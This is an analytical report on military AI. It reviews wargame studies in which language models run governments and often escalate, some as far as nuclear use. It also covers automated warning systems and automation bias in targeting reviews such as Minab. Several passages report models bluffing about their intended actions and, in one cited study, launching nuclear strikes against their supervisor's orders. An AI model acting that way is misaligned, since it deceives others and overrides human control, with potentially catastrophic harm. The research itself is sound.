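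CSIS points out that researchers have mostly supported the idea of flash wars with literature reviews and imagined scenarios. It adds that software trained on past crises should rarely predict war, because most crises don't lead to one. This is reassuring only if designers want the software to predict the most likely outcome. Designers of a warning system may set it to react to even a small chance of attack, because they fear a missed attack more than a false alarm.

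Speed also makes restraint harder to communicate. In a crisis, a leader often has to show both resolve and a willingness to hold fire. Johnson expects the second message, which is subtler, to get lost when machines shorten the time for decisions. AI also adds risks that neither side chose, such as hacked sensors and false alarms, and Johnson thinks these outweigh anything a state could gain from brinkmanship. But Johnson notes that backing down may cost a leader less prestige if the danger comes from machines rather than the other side's resolve. Schwartz and Horowitz offered a similar explanation for the British MPs who became more cautious when a nuclear threat was automated.

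Johnson admits that these arguments are mostly deductive. The CSIS players still used threats, reassurance and diplomacy, aimed mainly at Purple's leaders. This counts against the bolder thesis of the article *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply.

### A computer that measured Soviet fears

A state that relies on a machine can also be misled slowly. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer program to warn of an American nuclear attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed intelligence for the White House, described it in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The program, named VRYAN from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", compared the strength of the two superpowers using 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. Soviet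 experts reportedly chose the data by asking what had decided the Second World War.

The program gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60 but preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

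These scores measured strength and were not direct evidence of what Washington intended. The KGB's analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A fall in Soviet currency reserves could therefore bring the warning closer even if Washington had done nothing. The Soviet Union really was falling behind, and the program may have measured that accurately, but users who read the score as a sign of American intentions were relying on their own assumption. The Board suspected that the score carried extra weight because almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers.

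In a related effort, Operation RYAN, KGB officers abroad watched for signs of a coming attack, such as the level of supplies in blood banks and activity in the White House parking lot. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer cite the defector Oleg Gordievsky, who said that officers had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. Headquarters then became more alarmed and asked for more. This is good evidence that the KGB collected information selectively, but it is less clear how much these reports affected VRYAN's score, which also depended on statistics from Soviet planners.

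It is also unclear how much the program influenced Soviet leaders. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) reports that the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to forecast that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, and that a full intelligence alert followed within months. But it also mentions American naval and air operations close to Soviet territory, and memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had based any plan on VRYAN's results. An article in War on the Rocks (2021) questions the popular claim that the world came close to nuclear war in 1983, a danger some writers have blamed on computer models.

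Human judgment did both harm and good in this episode. In 1984, American intelligence analysts confidently told the president that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war, and the Board later concluded that the evidence had not justified their confidence. During Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983, Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The officers running the exercise saw signs of unusual Soviet activity but did nothing, though they had no guidance on what the signs might mean. The Board credited their instinct. A system programmed to match the other side's alert level would have raised NATO's own, giving the KGB's watchers a real alert to report.

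### The case for better-informed rivals

VRYAN was a crude program with bad assumptions, and a better one might have calmed the same leaders. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that automation could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Automation has already made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. The Soviets calculated that the American Pershing II missile would leave Moscow about eight minutes of warning. If software cut the time to check a warning from four minutes to one, leaders would have seven minutes to decide instead of four.

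Machines could also expose bluffs. A state that masses troops on a border may be planning an invasion or trying to frighten its neighbour. Software that searches satellite images for fuel stores and field hospitals could help tell which. A rival that can see real preparations is less likely to overreact to an empty threat or ignore a serious one. In the 2014 simulation, better sensors might have caught the Chinese submarines that the American side missed, but they would have helped less with the missiles, which the American side saw but misunderstood. A weak state that has kept itself safe by bluffing would also lose that protection.

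AI is most promising for identifying false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, was developing in 2024 to reject false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. But Agahi doubts that AI can judge whether a real launch is a threat, because that depends on the political situation. *Out of the Loop Again*, a 2025 paper on automated nuclear systems, adds that there is little real data on nuclear war to train such a system.

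Reducing false alarms would also change how people react to the alarms that remain. In the earlier example based on Petrov's night at Serpukhov-15, an alarm was 100 times more likely to be false than real. If software removed 99 of every 100 false alarms and still caught every attack, an alarm would be as likely to be real as false, and an officer in Petrov's position would have much less reason to doubt it. The total risk of a war by mistake would still fall unless leaders became at least 100 times as likely to act on each alarm. That could happen if they went from acting on one alarm in 200 to acting on one in two.

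Horowitz and colleagues accept that badly designed automation could make warning systems harder to understand and encourage people to rely on machines instead of their own judgment. They expect the riskiest systems to appear in states that fear losing their ability to retaliate. Those states may also have the least time to check their machines' output.

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the political scientist Erica Lonergan doubts that AI will affect deterrence in any single way. Lonergan compares AI to electricity, which armed forces use for many purposes, and thinks predictions that it will transform deterrence are hyped. Autonomy can make a threat more credible, but it weakens the promise to hold back if the rival complies, because the rival can't be sure anyone can stop the machine. Great speed has the same two effects. Better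 prediction should help both sides if the data are sound. Lonergan also cites Edward Geist, who expects AI to help states deceive each other, so rivals may see less of the battlefield than enthusiasts hope.

Lonergan's caution fits the evidence better than a general fear of flash wars or a general faith in sensors. Automation is likely to make a crisis safer when it detects broken satellites, and more dangerous when it controls an armed boat that nobody can recall and that operates under rules the other side doesn't know.

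### Measuring misreading

Neither RAND nor CSIS measured how accurately rivals read each other's intentions. Researchers could run many games with people on both sides and ask each team after every move what it had intended and what it thought the other had intended. They could then measure misreading by comparing each team's intentions with the other team's guesses. They would randomly assign each team crewed forces, automated forces whose rules the rival knew, or automated forces whose rules the rival didn't know. They could also secretly add faults and hacks to see whether the other side recognised them, and vary the time allowed for each reply to separate the effect of speed from that of secrecy. Players should come from several countries, since CSIS wanted more players from outside the United States.

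Warning software is easier to test, because governments have records of past false alarms. They could run old sensor data through new programs and count how many alarms disappear, then add simulated attacks to check that the programs still detect them. Officers should also take part in these trials, so that researchers can see whether they believe the remaining alarms too readily.

Games between AI players are easier to repeat than games between people. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) puts AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Such games can show how one model responds to another, but they can't show how a frightened human leader would respond to a model.

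## Whether AI models escalate more than human decision-makers

In most studies of this question, researchers have put large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of imaginary governments and recorded their choices. The models have often escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear war. These results don't show that models escalate more than people, because few of the studies included people facing the same crisis. In two that did, models and people often chose differently, but the models were not consistently more aggressive.

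### Eight countries run by one model

Many later studies cite the experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game, a single model played all eight invented countries, whose goals partly conflicted. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and could send messages to the others. Another model then summarised the consequences, and all eight countries received the summary the next day. The researchers tested five models from 2023 in three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination of model and situation ten times.

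All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly later. All of them built up their armed forces, even in neutral games, which began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in only 0.2 per cent of its actions in the neutral games, but this averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings to be more helpful and less harmful was by far the worst. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. It once wrote "We have it! Let's use it" to justify an attack, after noting that many countries have nuclear weapons.

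The study's main measure, an escalation score, is less informative than these counts. A country's score rises by 4 points for each act of posturing, 28 for each violent act and 60 for each nuclear strike, so fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. In the neutral games, GPT-4 scored 9.8 on average and Llama 2 scored 4.4, although GPT-4 committed no violence, while Llama 2 averaged six violent acts per game and also launched a nuclear strike in some games. Llama 2 scored lower partly because it took only about a third as many actions.

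Rivera and colleagues' study had no human players. They point out that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but those people played different games. They also suggest that models may have learned to escalate from academic writing, which covers how crises get worse more than how they end. Nobody has tested that explanation. Rivera and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

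### How much the wording matters

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reran the neutral game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two simple changes. The first was to lower the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, almost to zero. This cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. The second was to ask the model to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted. This cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare. The paper concludes that calls to restrict the use of such models in national security are premature.

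If fewer than 50 words of instructions can make a model much calmer, other instructions can probably make it more aggressive, and the official who writes them may not notice. Adl and Williams (2026) found a similar effect in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, in which eight newer models played 3,604 games about an American attempt to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to near its usual level.

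The Mistral experiment also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. A government can always avoid escalation by giving way, so a lower escalation score isn't necessarily better.

### The same crisis for experts and models

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added the missing human players in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams, and gave each team a crisis set in 2026, in which an American aircraft carrier and its escorts face many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. In the first move, the team sets rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. The president uses the weapon whatever the team recommends, and it misfires and causes Chinese casualties.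 In the second move, the team recommends how to respond to a China that wants either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. Each simulated a discussion among six advisers and then chose from the same 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while the more advanced models matched them on fewer, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. In an earlier version of the study by Lamparth and colleagues, with 107 experts in 21 teams, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 on eight.

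All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting, and after the misfire all three models were more likely to increase arms production. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when the researchers included the president's priorities in its briefing, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

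Overall aggressiveness depended on how the researchers asked for a decision. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seem to have been less aggressive than the experts when asked only to state a choice, and closer to them after simulating a discussion. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as the simulated discussion grew longer. Later papers sometimes cite this study as showing that models are more aggressive than people, which omits most of its findings.

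The best evidence for that claim comes from teams that de-escalated in their first move. In the second move, 65 per cent of these human teams took aggressive action, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The human figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so GPT-4's result may not differ from it, but the gap for the other two models is harder to attribute to chance.

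The simulated discussions were also poor. The imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model to make them debate. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's decisions. A model's simulation of six advisers who mostly agree is no substitute for the days of argument that preceded Kennedy's blockade of Cuba.

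In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people. Groups of students at American universities took part in four exercises, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then received the same briefings and menus of actions. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so a model choosing at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

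By the second round, the models' choices matched the students' no better than random picks would have. But one group of students is a weak standard, since another group might also have chosen differently. The study gives little support to the idea that models are always more warlike than people. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude increased severity the most, ChatGPT stayed fairly stable, and the students' increase was in between.

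### A nuclear contest between rival models

Kenneth Payne had argued that machines lack the emotions that shape human strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two imaginary countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

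On each turn, a model worked through the following steps without seeing what its opponent was doing:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgment.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose what it would really do, which could be different.

In the last step, the models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

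Payne measured bluffing by comparing what each model announced with what it then did. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced in more than 70 per cent of turns, and Gemini in half. Claude kept to its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle of the escalation ladder it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust.

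Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of the games. Payne also reports that tactical nuclear strikes, meaning strikes on military targets rather than cities, occurred in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be slightly too high, because it appears to count every action ranked at or above a limited strike, including threats to destroy cities, which Payne ranks above such a strike. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

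No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they chose 45 times, in about 7 per cent of decisions. Kennedy's private promise to remove the missiles from Turkey would have counted as a concession, but the game gave the models no private channel for making such a deal.

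GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models, but it won six of the eight that ended after a fixed 12 to 20 turns. The highest level it reached in a typical game rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities. In several games, opponents wrongly predicted from its earlier restraint that it would not strike. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning two of six games compared with all six of its open-ended ones.

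Payne admits that the effect of the deadline can't be separated from that of the rest of the scenario, because the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes. In one, the model was told that its government would fall and its people would be subjugated if it lost. In another, it was told that its enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that then used nuclear weapons may have been following instructions.

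A model's action reached the top of the ladder, all-out nuclear war, three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, in the scenario that called for nuclear action. The other two cases, both involving GPT-5.2, resulted from a rule that Payne added to represent accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would raise it by one to three steps without telling the opponent that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities. Both choices were close enough to all-out war for an accident to cause it, which is the risk Schelling illustrated with his climber.

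### One question at a time

The largest test so far found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, uses 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In about half of them, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate, and the model picks one of five answers: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The other scenarios concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and whether to stop another state from building them. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked eight models each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

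In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

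The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. An official who asked a question only once would not see this variation. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios.

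The models also chose nuclear options more often for some countries than for others, on average in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them. An earlier test by Jensen and others, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* summarises, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That test used different models and wasn't limited to nuclear questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about which countries prompt the most aggressive answers.

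### Why the results differ

The four main experiments asked the models to do very different things.

| | Length | Opponent | Aim given to the model | Nuclear result | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 14 turns | Copies of the same model | Its country's goals | Up to 0.2% of actions for four models, about 7% for the fifth | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 2 moves | A script | The president's priorities, including avoiding escalation | No nuclear options | 214 experts |
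| Payne | Up to 40 turns | Another model or a copy | To win a contest over territory | Nuclear use reported in 95% of games | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | 1 answer | None | To recommend an action | Use in under 2% of escalation answers | None |

Part of the gap between the last two rows arises because Payne's figures are shares of games, while those of Jensen and colleagues are shares of individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. Suppose a model has a 15 per cent chance of making a nuclear threat each turn, which is in the middle of the range that Jensen and colleagues found. If turns were independent, it would make at least one threat in 93 per cent of 16-turn games. Payne's three models made nuclear signals in 93 to 100 per cent of their games, so the two studies' findings on threats differ little.

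The two studies disagree about nuclear use. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games, but Payne's models did so in 64 to 86 per cent. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. A more likely reason is that conflict builds up over many turns as each side reacts to what the other has just done, which can't happen when a model answers a single question.

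Payne's rules also reward escalation. On each turn, the side whose action ranks higher gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. For example, a limited nuclear strike gains ground against a conventional assault. Threats against cities affect territory less until one side has used a nuclear weapon, which is another reason to use one. Both armies suffer losses, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins. Mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

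A sensible player under these rules would escalate, because a concession would usually lose ground. Payne treats the models' refusal to concede as puzzling and somewhat alarming, but it would be more alarming in a game where a concession could bring peace. Differences between the models are better evidence, because they all played under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

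The options offered also affect the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In those 12, they mostly proposed combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, or attached conditions to one of the original options, as real advisers would.

### Whether such games say anything about people

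Critics argue that a game between models is a poor guide to a human crisis. A model can't die in a nuclear war or lose an election afterwards. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev. Copies of one model also have the same tendencies. If a model tends to answer an arms build-up with its own, eight countries played by copies of it will produce an arms race, whereas one such country among seven cautious ones might not.

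Some of these criticisms also apply to human wargames, because nobody dies in them either. The fairest comparison is therefore between models and people playing the same game, not between a model's game and a real crisis. Both should receive the same briefing, aims, time limits and options, and face the same mixture of human and machine opponents. The options should include private offers, delay and requests for more information. Players should know whether winning means gaining territory or ensuring their country survives.

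Researchers would also need many human teams to measure how much people disagree with one another before concluding that a model disagrees with people. Rare events are especially hard to compare. If human teams used nuclear weapons in 1 per cent of games, there would be a 62 per cent chance of no nuclear use in a study with 48 teams. If the true rate were 3 per cent, the chance would still be 23 per cent. Researchers could use a study of that size to compare more common steps, such as blockades and conventional strikes, but not to show whether models are three times as likely as people to use nuclear weapons.

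OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these experiments, and no published test of this kind seems to cover them yet. Past results show no clear trend for predicting how the newer models would behave. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' game, but GPT-4o's choices were further from the experts' than GPT-4's were in the Taiwan crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and others of 12 models newer than those Rivera tested, including some designed to reason at length before answering. Better reasoning did not remove the danger, and models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

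### Models as advisers

Researchers who run these games reply to the critics that models can influence a crisis without commanding anything. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* gives the example of a staff officer at the US military's European headquarters who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. It argues that governments have already begun to use models this way and will not stop, so researchers should work out how to make the advice safer. Payne also says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and presents the games partly as preparation for a world where models help assess escalation and choose targets.

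This is a good reason to test models, but some tests are more relevant than others. The officer's request looks more like a question from Jensen and colleagues than like a 40-turn contest. In an adviser, inconsistent answers may be as serious a fault as aggressive ones. Two officers could ask the same model the same question and arrive at a meeting with different recommendations, one for a nuclear threat and the other for a diplomatic protest, each believing theirs was the model's usual answer. Asking the question several times and reporting how the answers differ would reduce this problem with little extra effort.

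None of these studies measured whether advice from a model makes officials escalate more. To find out, researchers could give teams of officials the same crisis and randomly assign each team a memo from a model, a memo from a human expert, or no memo. They could also show some of the teams with the model's memo how the model's answers varied when the question was repeated. If those teams chose less force than teams that saw only one answer, showing officials this variation would be useful. The results would also depend on how readily officials accept the model's advice.

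## Whether the human who approves a decision really makes it

Armed forces that buy targeting software and critics who fear it often agree that a person must approve each attack. This safeguard protects people only if the person refuses the right proposals. An officer who approves everything is formally in the loop but has no effect on which attacks go ahead.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

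Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, such as a recommendation to fire on a friendly aircraft. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgment.

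Aversion can also cause deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, lists the same disaster as a failure of interaction between people and machine. That description is vaguer, but it allows for the possibility that the crew misread the system's output.

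People rely more on the machine when they are short of time, have a heavy workload or face a difficult task, because they have less attention left for checking it. People who are confident in their own skill rely on it less, sometimes wrongly. One visible failure can put users off a normally reliable system, while a long run of good advice makes them stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As software improves, its users may therefore become less likely to notice the mistakes it still makes.

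### 9,000 adults and 236 cadets

Most experiments on automation bias have been small, American and unrelated to war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds, in which some identifying features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

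Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. People with middling familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch after its advice, doing so about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the least familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

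The other effects were smaller. Participants switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Describing the program as having "undergone extensive testing and training", instead of still being in testing, raised the switching rate by 1.7 points, and each practice round a participant got right lowered it by about one point. People deferred more to the human adviser when both advisers were described as extensively tested, but more to the AI when both were described as still in training.

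Switching isn't the same as automation bias, though, because the count of switches includes people who followed good advice. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The results are better evidence of what makes people defer to a machine than of when they defer too much.

The comparison with cadets isolates the mistakes better. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture themselves, those 702 followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task. The cadets also switched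 almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and they may have tried harder.

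Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion a far more common fault than automation bias. That figure looks inflated. They describe counting only the rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, and they count 1,592. But 702 people played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45 per cent of them, which makes only about 1,580 rounds with any AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, who had no reason to change anything.

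Neither experiment put anyone under fire or had a commander waiting for the answer. The experiments also could not detect errors of omission, because nobody could correct an answer unless an adviser had spoken.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter in separate incidents, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had identified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to E-International Relations, the system was almost autonomous but left the final launch decision to a person. That person lacked the information to challenge what the screen showed.

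The misidentification also made the crew appear to be the target, since a Patriot battery depends on its radar. An operator who wrongly refused to fire might have been killed. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid and continued because units habitually defaulted to the automatic settings. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the batteries had been given too much autonomy. The crew formally approved the launch, but the organisation had largely determined that decision in advance through its settings and habits.

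### Lavender

The evidence about Israel's Lavender system, which proposed suspected militants in Gaza as targets, is more disputed. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied this, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that analysts examined each target independently.

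Kahn and colleagues call the claim about seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the problem to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders required before an attack. This explanation changes where the decision is made, but doesn't make it safer. If commanders allowed attacks on anyone whom a program rated as at least 70 per cent likely to be a fighter, an officer could spend an hour confirming that a man's score was 70. About three in every ten people approved with that score would still be people who are not fighters. The person who chose the threshold, possibly without seeing any names, would have made most of the decision.

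### Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians there, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. O'Connor reports that by late November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. Most of what follows therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

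The school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Satellite images had for years shown separate walls and entrances and a playground. An American analyst noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, which cited US media. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying the *Los Angeles Times*, identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. The unreleased review also reportedly blames cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for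 Deadly US Strike* (2026).

AI's role is harder to establish. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are true, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the information.

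Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gave a different account in March, based on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. On this account, the compound was a fixed target and would have come from a list that human analysts had built over decades and military lawyers had examined. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. The American military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. Software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel might have caught the mistake if a reviewer had asked for it.

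The two accounts agree that an out-of-date record was the cause, and disagree mainly about whether people would have checked it more carefully without Maven. The later reports deserve more weight on that point because they rest on officials involved in the inquiry, but nobody outside the government can settle it without the findings. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the retired general David Petraeus's view that a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but anyone who relied on that record to approve the strike would have wrongly believed that the military base was still there.

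### Minutes for each target

The table shows how long reviewers would have for each target at the pace of the Iran war's first day, roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours, if they worked 12-hour shifts and did nothing else. The numbers of reviewers are assumptions.

| Reviewers | Minutes per target, one check | Minutes per check, two separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 |
| 50 | 36 | 18 |
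| 200 | 144 | 72 |

At the 20 seconds alleged for Lavender, one officer could approve all 1,000 in less than six hours.

These figures understate the care that goes into fixed targets, since analysts may have studied them for years before the war. But a review from 2015 can't reveal a school that appeared afterwards. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the Minab school. If such a search and a look at a recent satellite image took ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people, whom a military able to strike that many targets in a day can find. Speed is therefore a poor excuse for skipping the check on buildings, though a better one for a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes. Steven Feldstein, whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks that operators' time to review targets in general has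 become "exceedingly small".

### What a real decision needs

The cases suggest four conditions:

- **Time.** The reviewer needs long enough to look for a mistake, not just to read the recommendation.
- **Independent information.** A reviewer who sees only the program's own data can confirm only that the program read it correctly. Suppose one check misses a tenth of errors. A second check that draws on different evidence could cut this to one in 100, but a second look at the same stale database would still miss one in ten.
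- **Authority to refuse.** The officer must be able to stop the attack, and the attack must not go ahead by default while the officer is still thinking.
- **No penalty for refusing.** The officer's career must not depend on the number of approvals.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a program is right 99 times in 100, then 1,000 proposals contain about ten mistakes. A good reviewer might catch five of them and wrongly reject 2 per cent of the sound proposals, or about 20, so four out of five refusals would be wrong. A commander looking at that record will see somebody who mostly obstructs good attacks, even though the reviewer has halved the number of bad ones. The reviewer may conclude the same and stop refusing proposals.

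Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI could supply the missing second source if it compares new images with old records, but it could also give tired staff another reason to assume that the checking has been done.

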